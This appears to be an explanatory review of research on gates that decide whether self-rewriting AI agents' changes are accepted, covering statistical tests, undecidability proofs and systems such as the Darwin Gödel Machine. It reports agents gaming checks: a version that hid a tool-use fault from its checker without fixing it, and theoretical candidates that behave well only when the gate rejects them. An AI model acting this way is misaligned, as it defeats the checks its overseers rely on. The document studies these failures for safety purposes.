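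A second experiment used artificial candidates, some helpful, some harmful and some with no effect. When each change faced a separate 5% test, 3.4% to 4% of runs included a wrong acceptance. The error budget cut this to 0.2% or less, but nearly all the wrong acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect. The separate tests accepted a harmful change in at most one run out of 2,000. The budget also made the gate miss more improvements. When even the best candidates offered only small gains, the gate accepted about 0.3 improvements per run with the budget and 1.3 with separate tests. In all four versions of this experiment, the full rule cost more and ended with a lower score.

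Separate tests are the better trade-off for a series of forty attempts like these, but they give no protection over an unlimited series. A useless change can also do harm by making the code harder to maintain. Designers who only want to prevent real harm would do better to put a budget on harmful changes than on all changes that fail to help.

### One real acceptance and one rejection

The revised paper also reports a run with a real learning system, an image classifier trained on photographs in 100 categories (ImageNet-100). In each of two rounds, Wu and colleagues trained three copies of the incumbent with different learning rates and selected the copy that did best on development images. The gate then compared that copy with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of about 50,000 images.

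In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. The second round started from this new version. Its best copy had gained 0.4 points on the development images, but on the fresh draws only the copy was right 401 times and only the incumbent 405 times, so the gate rejected it. In a final check on 12,804 other images, the original classifier scored 65.4%, while the accepted and rejected versions both scored 77.4% to one decimal place.

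Each comparison took about half a minute, while training the three copies took over an hour. Gathering evidence is quick when the test cases are labelled photographs, but takes much longer when each case is a bug that an agent has to repair. The run shows that the whole procedure can be carried out on a real system. But the gate made only two decisions, which is too few to measure how often it errs, and an ordinary 5% test would have made the same ones.

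In their revision, Wu and colleagues no longer count several earlier results as certified improvements. These include two acceptances in a run of 40 proposals on ImageNet-100 and positive results on CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, and LunarLander, a simulated landing task. On CIFAR-10, 25 paired training runs showed an average gain of 2.35 points, but with so few pairs the simple test has a margin of error of about 49 points, even if it uses the whole 5% budget at once. On CIFAR-100, they now report a gain of 1.5 points over 30 matched pairs and attribute the previously reported 5.5-point difference to a comparison with a different baseline.

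### Tests that allow early looks

In an ordinary test, the designers fix the number of cases in advance and check the result once. A gate that checks after every batch and stops at the first pass gives a useless candidate many chances to pass by luck, so its real error rate is higher than the stated one. Anytime-valid tests keep the error rate within the stated limit no matter how often the gate checks the results or when it stops.

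The version in the revised paper works like a series of bets. The gate starts with a bankroll of 1 and stakes a fixed fraction of it on the candidate in every pair. If that fraction is a fifth, the bankroll grows by 20% when only the candidate is right, shrinks by 20% when only the incumbent is right, and stays the same when both get the same result. The gate accepts the candidate once the bankroll reaches 1/α_k.

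If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets don't make money on average. The chance that the bankroll ever reaches 40 is then at most 1 in 40, because otherwise stopping at that moment would make money on average. This is Ville's inequality. The first attempt has a share of 2.5%, so its threshold is 40, which a candidate could reach with 21 wins in a row. The threshold at the tenth attempt is 2,200, which takes 43 wins in a row.

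Bet size affects which improvements the gate can find. A candidate that wins 55% of all pairs and loses the rest is clearly better, but if each bet is a fifth of the bankroll, the bankroll slowly shrinks in the long run because the losses slightly outweigh the gains. If each bet is a tenth, the bankroll grows. A gate can divide its bankroll among several bet sizes beforehand, but it can't count only the best-performing one afterward.

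The experiment with artificial candidates used bets of a fifth and at most 512 pairs per attempt, which partly explains why the full rule accepted so few small improvements. At the tenth attempt, a candidate that wins 55% of pairs had less than a 5% chance of passing. Wu and colleagues calculate that even the best test with the same share of the budget and the same 512 pairs would accept this candidate at most 15% of the time.

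### Why the acceptances may run out

If the shares keep shrinking and the amount of evidence doesn't grow, later candidates have less and less chance of passing. Wu and colleagues prove that only finitely many changes will ever pass if three conditions hold:

- The shares α_k add up to at most δ.
- Each attempt uses fresh evidence, and the test would accept a candidate with no effect with a probability of at most α_k.
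- There is a fixed number C such that no set of results is more than C times as likely with the actual candidate as with one that has no effect.

Under the third condition, even an excellent candidate passes with probability at most C × α_k. The expected number of acceptances over all time is therefore at most C × δ. Because this number is finite, the probability of infinitely many acceptances is zero.

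Suppose each attempt may use only ten pairs, with no ties. C is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and with a 5% budget the expected number of acceptances is at most 51. The gate would stop accepting changes much sooner. From the seventh attempt on, even ten wins out of ten are not enough, because a candidate with no effect wins all ten pairs with a probability of 1/1,024, or about 0.098%, and the seventh attempt's share is only 0.089%. With 512 pairs per attempt, the theorem still applies, but its limit is far too large to indicate when acceptances will stop.

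Designers can avoid this by allowing more pairs in later attempts. The number of pairs needed to detect a gain of fixed size grows slowly (see the table of sample sizes). They could also restore the budget after a while, as BAC does, but the guarantee would then cover each window instead of the agent's whole lifetime.

### A budget with a tolerance

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a larger system, called SEA, that includes a similar gate. The language model stays fixed, and the agent changes the prompts, tools and settings around it. The gate splits its 5% budget across attempts using a different formula, which also works for an unlimited number of attempts. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower limit for the gain. It then reduces that limit in case the change alters the conditions under which it is tested.

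Unlike Wu and colleagues' gate, this one accepts a change if the lower limit is at least −0.02. It therefore guards against drops of more than 2 points, but not against smaller ones. Since each change is compared with the current version, ten of these smaller drops could lower the score by up to 20 points. The Reset policy allows the same bio-creep, and the error budget doesn't prevent it.

Sengupta acknowledges that the combined system has not been proved safe, and the experiments provide little evidence about the gate. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a run with only the gate switched on solved 36, compared with 29 for a control run with all the system's algorithms off. But the gate had accepted no changes, so both runs used the same configuration, and Sengupta attributes the seven-task difference to chance. The full system was run without the gate, because one round of the gate's tests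 took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for everything else. It solved 34 tasks, five more than the control. That gain is smaller than the difference attributed to chance, although a second model also gained four tasks.

### Protecting what already works

A candidate that fixes old failures may break things that used to work. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, first released as "Safe Harness Self-Evolution", therefore measures fixes and breakages separately. Its main rule requires a minimum gain on tasks where the incumbent fails and limits the average change, up or down, on tasks where the incumbent succeeds.

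Suppose the coding agent fails on 30% of its tasks, and a candidate fixes a third of those failures, which adds 10 points to the overall score. If the average change on the other 70% is at most 5 points, the candidate can lose at most 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points there. It is therefore at least 6.5 points better overall, minus an allowance for measurement error. The paper also uses an error budget for the whole series of changes. With high probability, the agent's total improvement is at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each accepted step.

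The rule stops accepting changes once the agent's score is high enough. If the agent already succeeds on 97% of tasks, no candidate can add more than 3 points, but the rule assumes a possible loss of 0.97 × 5 = 4.85 points. It therefore rejects even a candidate that repairs every failure and breaks nothing. A second rule avoids this by using each candidate's measured losses instead of the largest loss allowed. Even so, gains get smaller as the agent approaches a perfect score, and smaller gains are harder to verify. In the worst case, the expected number of test runs grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap, whatever rule the gate uses.

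A gate with few tests can miss real improvements, as happened in an experiment on DS-1000, a benchmark of data science programming problems. The agent proposed 288 changes, and the gate, which had 48 validation tasks for each group of proposals, accepted two. Later estimates from separate tasks suggested that between 26% and 39% of the proposals met the target, depending on how the agent had produced them. These estimates are very uncertain, and a proposal could meet the target and still make the agent worse overall, because the target allowed an average change of 50 points on tasks that the agent already solved. But at least one rejected change was clearly an improvement. Its estimated gain from repaired failures was 14.6 points, with a lower limit of 3.8, just short of the 5 that the gate required. Further runs on the separate tasks confirmed an overall gain of at least 5.5 points.

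## Can an automatic gate stop every bad change and still admit the good ones?

The gate in the DS-1000 experiment rejected a real improvement because it had too few tests to confirm it. More tests could have prevented that mistake, but no amount of testing can make an automatic gate right about every possible candidate. Moser and colleagues prove this by showing how to build, for any gate, a candidate that the gate wrongly accepts or rejects.

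### A candidate that does the opposite

The proof uses a very simple true score. There is one fixed task, and J(p) is 1 if agent p finishes it and answers "1". If p gives any other answer or never finishes, J(p) is 0. The incumbent p answers "0", so its score is 0. The candidate q works as follows:

1. It runs the gate's program V on the pair (p, q).
2. If V accepts q, it answers "0".
3. If V rejects q, it answers "1".

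The first step requires q to have a copy of its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. Because V always finishes, q does too.

There are two cases:

- **V accepts q.** Then q answers "0" and scores 0, which is no better than p. The gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement, so it is not sound.
- **V rejects q.** Then q answers "1" and scores 1, which is better than p. The gate has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

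A designer could patch the gate to classify this q correctly. But the patched gate is a different program, and the same construction produces another candidate that it fails to classify correctly.

The argument applies to any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some behaviours score higher than others. For example, a candidate coding agent could repair bugs if the gate rejects it, but close bug reports without repairing anything if the gate accepts it.

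### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the gate

A searcher has an easier task than a gate because it doesn't have to judge every candidate. It receives the program that generates the proposals and has to return one improvement if there is one. Moser and colleagues show that no searcher can always do this either. Their generator proposes a candidate q first and then proposes the incumbent over and over. q runs the searcher on this generator and outputs "0" if the searcher picks q, and "1" otherwise. If the searcher picks q, it has picked a candidate no better than the incumbent. If it doesn't, q is the only improvement on the list, and the searcher has missed it.

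Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate may toss coins and only has to be right about each pair with a probability of at least two thirds. If it always finishes, only finitely many sequences of tosses matter for any pair. An ordinary program could try them all, calculate the probability of acceptance, and accept the candidate if that probability is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate without coins, which the first theorem rules out.

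Designers might instead hide the gate's code so that no agent can copy it into a candidate. This makes it harder to find a candidate that the gate misjudges, but one still exists, so the gate isn't sound and complete for all programs. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because an agent that sees which of its proposals pass can gradually learn to predict the gate's decisions. A gate that remembers earlier decisions isn't sound and complete either, because in every state of its memory there is a candidate it would misjudge.

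### How much of this is new?

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's 1953 theorem, which concerns yes-or-no questions about what programs do. No procedure that always finishes can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Whether q scores higher than a fixed incumbent p is a question of this kind. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) had already linked Rice's theorem to self-improving software, and Zhang and colleagues also prove that improvement is undecidable in general.

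Moser and colleagues claim to add three things to Rice's theorem. Their proof constructs the candidate that defeats the gate, whereas Rice's theorem shows only that no perfect gate exists. They extend the result to searchers, which need to find only one improvement and can read the code that generates the proposals. They also identify limits under which guarantees are possible again. The result about searchers is probably the most substantial addition, because Rice's theorem doesn't cover such procedures.

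### Why gates that demand proof miss infinitely many improvements

A gate can avoid wrong acceptances by requiring a certificate, such as a formal proof, that it can check in a finite time. The Gödel machine is the best-known example. If the proof system is sound, so is the gate, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many improvements. With their simple score, the argument runs as follows:

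1. A program can list every pair (p, q) that the gate could ever accept, by trying every certificate on every pair.
2. Suppose the gate missed only finitely many improvements. Adding those pairs to the list would make it a complete list of improvements.
3. Take a program q that answers "1". To find out whether some other program p ever answers "1", run p and watch the list at the same time. Either p answers "1", or q is an improvement on p and the pair (p, q) eventually appears on the list.
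4. This method would settle, for every program, whether it ever answers "1". That is a version of the halting problem, which no program can solve.

In this argument, the missing proofs are about incumbents that never answer. If the incumbent is known to answer "0", the gate can certify every improvement, because the certificate only has to include the number of steps the candidate takes to answer "1".

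When the requirement is that something must never happen, the difficulty comes from the candidate itself. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to the customer file. A program searches through all possible certificates for one that proves the program safe, and deletes the file if it finds one. If the gate's rules allowed such a certificate, the program would find it and delete the file, so the rules would have certified an unsafe program. If the rules are sound, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and never touches the file. The program is therefore safe, but the gate can never certify it. The program is only a fixed amount longer than the gate's certificate checker.

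Unsafe programs are easier to identify, because anyone who runs one for long enough will see it delete the file. But a program that hasn't deleted the file after a million steps may still do so at the next one.

### What time limits restore

The impossibility results depend on programs that may run for any length of time. Suppose a test counts an answer only if it arrives within T steps, and the generator may make at most B proposals, each within its own time limit. A searcher can then run every proposal and return the first one that scores higher than the incumbent on the test. Moser and colleagues prove that this searcher returns only candidates with higher test scores and always finds an improvement if the proposals include one. The limits may vary, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance.

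The self-referential candidate fails here because it runs out of time. The searcher runs each candidate for up to T steps, so its whole search takes longer than T steps. A candidate that runs a copy of the searcher can't finish the search and return an answer within T steps, so it scores 0.

Such a search can take a lot of computing time. If the coding agent proposes 100 candidates and the gate tests each on 100 old bug reports for up to ten minutes per report, the search can take 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days on one machine.

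Pérez-Acle shows that no checker can be right about every program and always save time by reading the code instead of running it. Suppose a checker must decide whether a program will delete the customer file within an hour. The program can run the checker on its own code, delete the file if the verdict is "safe", and otherwise do nothing. If the checker needs only ten minutes, either verdict will be wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore spend roughly the whole hour on this program, and the company could have spent the same hour running it in a sealed test environment. A faster checker must decline to judge some programs or get some wrong.

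If a machine has finite memory, every question about it has a computable answer in principle, but computing that answer can take too long to be practical. A program with only 100 bits of memory can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. For some programs of roughly that size, a checker that is always right needs a comparable number of steps.

### Five accepted changes that halve the true score

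Time limits restore the guarantee, but only for the score measured within those limits. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which every step raises this measured score and lowers the true score.

Suppose there are ten tasks. The proxy score counts the tasks that an agent solves within the time limit, and the true score counts the tasks that it solves at all. The first version solves all ten, but always too slowly to count. Each change makes the agent fast at one task and unable to solve another:

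| Version | Solved in time (proxy score) | Solved too late | Never solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **After change 1** | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| **After change 2** | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| **After change 3** | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| **After change 4** | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **After change 5** | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the proxy score accepts all five changes, and the agent can then solve only half of what it could at first. No candidate in this series contains a copy of the gate or tries to mislead it.

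This decline differs from the bio-creep that Feng and colleagues studied, where each update was allowed to make one measure slightly worse. Here the measured score rises every time, so comparing each version with the original under the same time limit doesn't reveal the problem. An error budget doesn't help either, because fresh tests with the same limit would correctly confirm each gain in the proxy score.

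The company can detect the decline by occasionally giving both the original and the latest version enough time to finish, which would show that the original solves ten tasks and the latest version five. Moser and colleagues recommend such checks, but they leave open how fast the true score can fall when an agent adapts its proposals to the schedule of checks. The example also assumes that a late answer is as valuable as a prompt one. If the company has no use for late answers, the proxy score is the true score, and all five changes are improvements.

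### Limited total risk and unlimited total benefit

Another approach allows a gate to make mistakes but limits how many it may make in total. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint, asks whether a gate can do this and still keep accepting useful changes. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is unsafe, and let TPRₙ (the true positive rate) be the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens makes two demands:

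- **Bounded risk.** The sum δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
- **Unbounded benefit.** The sum TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

The second demand excludes gates that eventually stop accepting anything. It counts safe changes, whether or not they make the agent better.

The main theorem covers classifier gates, which reduce each change to a list of features and decide from those features whether it is safe. It assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so any set of features found among safe changes also occurs among unsafe ones. A gate that becomes stricter to keep out more unsafe changes then loses safe ones too. Scrivens expresses this in a standard inequality:

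TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

The constants C and β depend on how much the two groups overlap, and β is between 0 and 1. If the features reduce to a single number that follows a bell curve in each group, with the average for safe changes one standard deviation higher (a separation of 1), then C can be about 2.72 and β two thirds. If the designers set δₙ to 0.01/n², the total risk is about 1.6%, and the inequality limits TPRₙ to about 0.126/n^(4/3). These limits add up to about 0.45, so even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than one on average over its lifetime.

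The theorem applies when the risk δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p greater than 1, such as 1/n². Scrivens acknowledges that when the risks fall more slowly but still have a finite sum, as with 1/(n × (ln n)²), the best possible classifier may meet both demands.

A second theorem, which also covers the exception, limits what a classifier can achieve in a fixed number of steps. Suppose the gate reviews a million proposals and the total risk may be 1, so each time it may accept an unsafe change with a probability of one in a million. With a separation of 1, the gate must set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average for unsafe changes. That is 3.75 above the average for safe changes, so it accepts only about 87 in a million of them. Scrivens compares this ceiling of 87 acceptances with roughly 500,000 for a different kind of gate, which he calls a verifier.

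### Is the comparison with the verifier fair?

The verifier starts from a set of weights that a computationally intensive check has shown to be safe. In the main example, the weights control a simulated robot that always stays at least a distance m from any obstacle. Suppose changing the weights by d moves the robot's path by at most L × d. Any change smaller than m/L then keeps the robot clear of the obstacles. The verifier accepts all such changes and rejects every larger one, so it never accepts an unsafe change if m and L are correct.

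Scrivens argues that "both gates face the same test" because both judge changes from the same source. The experiments in the companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), undermine this claim. When the verifier was given changes as large as those given to the other gates, it accepted none. In a run where it accepted all 500 changes, the changes were about 30 times smaller. The figure of 500,000 also depends on changes small enough for the verifier to accept about half of them. Scrivens concedes that no gate is necessary if every available change is small enough to be safe.

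The number of acceptances is also a poor measure of benefit when the changes are tiny. In one experiment, Scrivens steered the changes towards better performance, and 200 accepted steps improved the robot's score by about 3%.

To go further, the agent must leave the safe region and pass the more demanding check again. In a trial on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, this happened at 42 of 200 training steps. The check used ten prompts, and the model passed every time. When Scrivens repeated the trial with a 50-prompt check, the model failed 20 of 49 checks and was still failing at the end. L can only be estimated for a model of this size, so the guarantee holds only if the estimate is high enough. In one of five runs with a simulated robot arm among obstacles, where L was also estimated, the verifier accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks.

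The contrast between classifiers and verifiers is also flawed, because the theorem about classifiers assumes that unsafe changes occur wherever safe ones do. This is false in the region around the known safe weights, where every change is safe. A classifier given the distance from those weights as a feature could accept exactly the same changes as the verifier. The verifier's advantage comes from knowing m, L and a safe starting point, and any gate could use that knowledge.

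The ceiling of 87 depends heavily on the assumed separation. The same formula gives about 2,900 for a separation of 2, about 40,000 for 3, and about 600,000 for 5, which is more than the verifier's total. If the gate's score is an average over independent test cases, using 25 times as many cases increases the separation from 1 to 5. As with the statistical tests whose acceptances run out, the limit applies to a gate whose evidence per attempt stays fixed. Scrivens could reply that so much testing amounts to the resource-intensive check that the gate is meant to replace. The result is therefore best read as a useful warning about the limits of gates that do little testing and judge changes from weak evidence.

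### What the theorems leave open about real systems

Moser and colleagues prove that every gate misjudges at least one candidate, but the agent may never propose that candidate. They don't claim that useful gates are impossible or that any particular system is broken. Their theorem also doesn't show that any particular candidate is impossible to judge. A program that immediately outputs "0" and stops is easy to verify, even though it is written in a language that can also express the hardest candidates to judge.

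*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues from Rice's theorem and related results that the abilities that make a system generally intelligent also prevent any algorithm from certifying it, and that practical, bounded checks fail too. But a theorem about all possible programs doesn't establish this for a system whose designers restrict which changes it may propose. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity* similarly notes that programs written with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem that Rice's theorem raises for arbitrary ones.

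Pérez-Acle looked for difficult cases by simulating 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". This result is reassuring about accidental failures, but a self-improving agent doesn't propose programs at random. If it keeps whatever passes the gate, it may come to favour candidates that exploit the gate's mistakes, even if it never copies the gate's code.

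A gate can still give a useful guarantee if its designers don't require a correct verdict on every program. Pérez-Acle separates the programs a gate must admit from those it may admit. The gate then needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. Suppose the company promises to accept any of 1,000 prompts its engineers have already tested and approved. It can keep this promise with a gate that accepts only those prompts, without determining whether anything else is safe.

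## What happened when agents that rewrite their own code were built?

Most of the self-rewriting agents that researchers have built use simpler acceptance rules than proofs or error budgets, and some accept nearly any new version that runs. The agents' scores still rose, in some cases by a lot, but it is harder to tell how much of the increase was real.

### Undoing changes that did not pay

The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber developed in the 1990s, is one of the oldest rules for self-modification. It lets an agent make any change immediately, without a prior check, and later undoes the change if reward has not come in faster since. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes the rule and several experiments with it.

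Before each change, the agent saves a copy of what it is about to overwrite. At each checkpoint, the algorithm calculates the reward per time step since the latest surviving change and compares it with the reward per time step since the surviving change before that. If the newer rate isn't higher, the algorithm restores the saved copy and moves on to the next most recent change.

Suppose an agent has 10 points at step 100, when it makes change A, and 40 points at step 200, when it makes change B. At step 300 it has 60 points. It has averaged 0.25 points per step since A (50 points in 200 steps) but only 0.2 since B (20 points in 100 steps), so the algorithm undoes B. It keeps A because 0.25 is higher than the agent's lifetime average of 0.2 points per step (60 points in 300 steps).

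A change gets credit for everything that follows it, including rewards from later changes that it made possible. But it can be reevaluated and undone at any later checkpoint.

In one experiment, an agent could alter the table of probabilities from which it generated its own program. The program could include the instructions that alter the table, so the agent could also change how it changed itself. It had to learn five functions of increasing difficulty, from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸. After about 100 million trials it computed the last one almost perfectly, whereas random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials. The agent made roughly 500,000 changes to itself, of which about 200 were still in force at the end.

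Another experiment compared a maze learner with and without the rule, each at its best learning rate. When the learner carried its experience through the whole series of tasks, the rule cut total steps from 1.82 million to 0.87 million. It left 63 changes in force, compared with 996 for the learner that never undid anything. Some of the changes the rule removed had fitted the learner so closely to the fifth goal that it was slow to find the sixth.

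In these small worlds, the designers cared only about reward, so the proxy score and the true score were the same. But the agent runs only once, so the algorithm has a single observation of each change, and a useless change survives if the tasks happen to get easier after it. Schmidhuber and colleagues also let the agent postpone its own checkpoints so that it could learn how long to wait for delayed rewards, but this means a bad change can delay its own evaluation. The algorithm also restores only the program, so if a coding agent deletes a customer file, going back to its old code doesn't bring the file back.

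### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (2011), Schmidhuber called his rule "a very simple but general method waiting to be re-discovered". Most builders of recent systems instead start from a language model that can already write code and let it rewrite the software around itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces this line of work from Gödel Agent to the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors.

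In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave an agent access to its own Python code, including its tools, prompts and way of working. The agent could not change its language model's weights or the procedure that decides which version to modify next. The starting agent was deliberately crude, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The editing tool could change a file only by replacing the whole file.

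Each of the 80 rounds goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. A separate model reads the log of a task from the parent's tests and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts a set of benchmark tasks.
5. It joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code.

The acceptance rule is therefore so lenient that a new version can score lower than its parent and still be accepted. Even so, only about half of the versions in the SWE-bench run could still edit code.

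The score matters when the system picks the next parent. Each version gets a weight of

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is its benchmark score and n is the number of its working children. A version that scores 50% and has four children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores only 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick it.

The reason for keeping weaker versions is that a change can lower the score at first and still prepare the way for a better one. In the SWE-bench run, the ancestry of the best agent includes two such drops, and a gate that demanded a higher score every time would have cut that line off at the first of them. Zhang and colleagues also tried versions of the system without some of its parts:

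| | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting agent** | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| **Full system** | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| **Always modifies the best version so far** | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| **Starting agent writes every change** | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| **Always modifies the latest working version** | 23.0% | 14.0% |

SWE-bench Verified is a part of SWE-bench that people had checked for solvable tasks, and Polyglot contains tasks in several programming languages.

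In one comparison version, the starting agent wrote every change, so the improved agents never used their new skills on their own code. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of that 30-point gain therefore seems to have come from an ordinary search for better tools. The other 11 points suggest that an agent that codes better is also better at improving itself, but the comparison versions have no reported spread across runs. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

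The Polyglot figure of 38% comes from the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%. Luck probably explains part of the gap between 38% and 30.7%, because the search selected agents for their scores on those 50 tasks.

### Did the improvements carry over?

A better test of a real gain is to take the finished agent somewhere it has never been. Zhang and colleagues swapped the language model, the benchmark and the programming language:

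| Where the agent evolved | What changed in the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| **SWE-bench** | o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| **SWE-bench** | Polyglot as the benchmark | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| **Polyglot** | SWE-bench as the benchmark | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| **Polyglot** | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model | 32.0% | 33.3% |
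| **Polyglot** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 35.6% | 36.8% |

An agent that had evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one that had evolved on all of them.

The strongest result is in the third row. The agent from the SWE-bench run had never seen Polyglot, yet it did nearly as well on that benchmark as the agent that had evolved on it. In the SWE-bench run, the model that proposed improvements could read the benchmark's hidden tests, which raised the worry that it might hard-code answers. Zhang and colleagues found no hard-coded answers when they looked through the agents' changes, and hard-coded SWE-bench answers would not have helped on Polyglot.

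The results in the last two rows are much weaker. A gain of just over one point is hardly evidence that the improvements generalise across models, though Zhang and colleagues treat both rows that way. The Polyglot run used o3-mini to solve the tasks, and many of the changes may have fixed that model's difficulties with the starting agent's tools.

The result in the first row also reflects a weak starting point. With the starting agent's tools, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor, which had scored 20%, so the tools were evidently holding both models back. One change that led to many later improvements let the agent replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file, which was a real improvement but one an engineer would have made at the start.

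### A perfect score for the wrong reason

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to try to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes reported running a tool when it hadn't. An automatic check looked for signs of the fault and scored each version out of 2. One version reduced the fault and scored 1.67. Another scored 2 after only two changes, but it hid the fault from the check without fixing it.

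A gate based on the score would have selected the second version. Zhang and colleagues found the problem by inspecting the code. They had already hidden the check from the agent while it modified itself, and they report that such cases were more common when the agent could see the check.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent that Maxime Robeyns and colleagues released in 2025, also edits its own code while the language model stays fixed. It follows a greedier rule, always continuing from the version with the best score. In the table of variants, the one that uses this rule imitates SICA.

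SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both rely on the assumption that an agent which scores well will also have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, using the search trees from finished runs to compare the score that guided the search with the best success rate among each agent's later descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, it was 0.27 for SICA and 0.38 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none.

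Their own system can change the same things, but it chooses parents by the record of their clade, which in biology means an ancestor and all its descendants. It divides the number of tests that the agent and its descendants have passed by the number they have taken. Suppose agent A passed 12 of its 20 tests and its descendants passed 15 of 60, while agent B passed 8 of 20 and its descendants 36 of 60. A has the better score of its own, 60% against 40%, but its clade passed only 27 of 80 tests, or 34%, while B's passed 44 of 80, or 55%. The system will therefore usually build on B. To give agents with few results a chance, it draws a random value from the plausible range for each clade and picks the agent whose clade drew the highest. Like the success-story algorithm, it credits an early change with the results of later changes that build on it.

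The clade record predicted later success better, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. If every agent counts equally, the advantage on SWE-bench shrinks, with correlations of 0.51 for the clade record, 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the advantage on Polyglot grows. Part of the advantage may also come from having more data, because an agent's own score often rests on a few tasks, which makes it a noisy predictor.

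Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to every clade's true potential could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that proofs use no resources. A real system has only an estimate of that potential, so the theorem explains why the measure was chosen but doesn't guarantee anything about the changes the system accepts.

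In a comparison with a budget of 800 task attempts each, all three systems began with the same agent:

| | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot | Computing time on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting agent** | 40.0% | 20.3% | |
| **SICA** | 50.0% | 25.4% | 572 hours |
| **Darwin Gödel Machine** | 53.3% | 27.1% | 2,385 hours |
| **Huxley-Gödel Machine** | 56.7% | 30.5% | 347 hours |

SICA's SWE-bench run broke down before using half its budget because its queries grew too long for the language model. The saving in computing time is large, though part of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel. The lead in accuracy is small, since the three systems solved 30, 32 and 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and chance alone can move a score by about four tasks either way.

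### Leaving the benchmark out

All these systems spend most of their effort on running benchmark tasks. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent could improve without running those tasks. In their system, ELITE, the language model reads the current agent's code, looks for limitations and proposes seven improvements. It builds each one separately, starting from that same code. It then reads the resulting versions, decides which of the new mechanisms fit together, and writes those into a single candidate.

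Fixed scripts decide whether to accept a candidate. They check that the code compiles and loads, that it keeps the required interfaces, and that it has changed only permitted files, then test the tool calls and the main loop. If the candidate passes, it replaces the incumbent. The scripts don't measure how well the candidate solves tasks. This isn't an attempt at a sound gate, because it accepts a harmful change as readily as a helpful one if the program still runs.

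Ren and colleagues ran ELITE against the two Gödel machines from the same starting agent. The others used results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, to guide their search. These are averages over three runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting agent** | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | |
| **Darwin Gödel Machine** | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 |
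| **Huxley-Gödel Machine** | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 |
| **ELITE** | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 |

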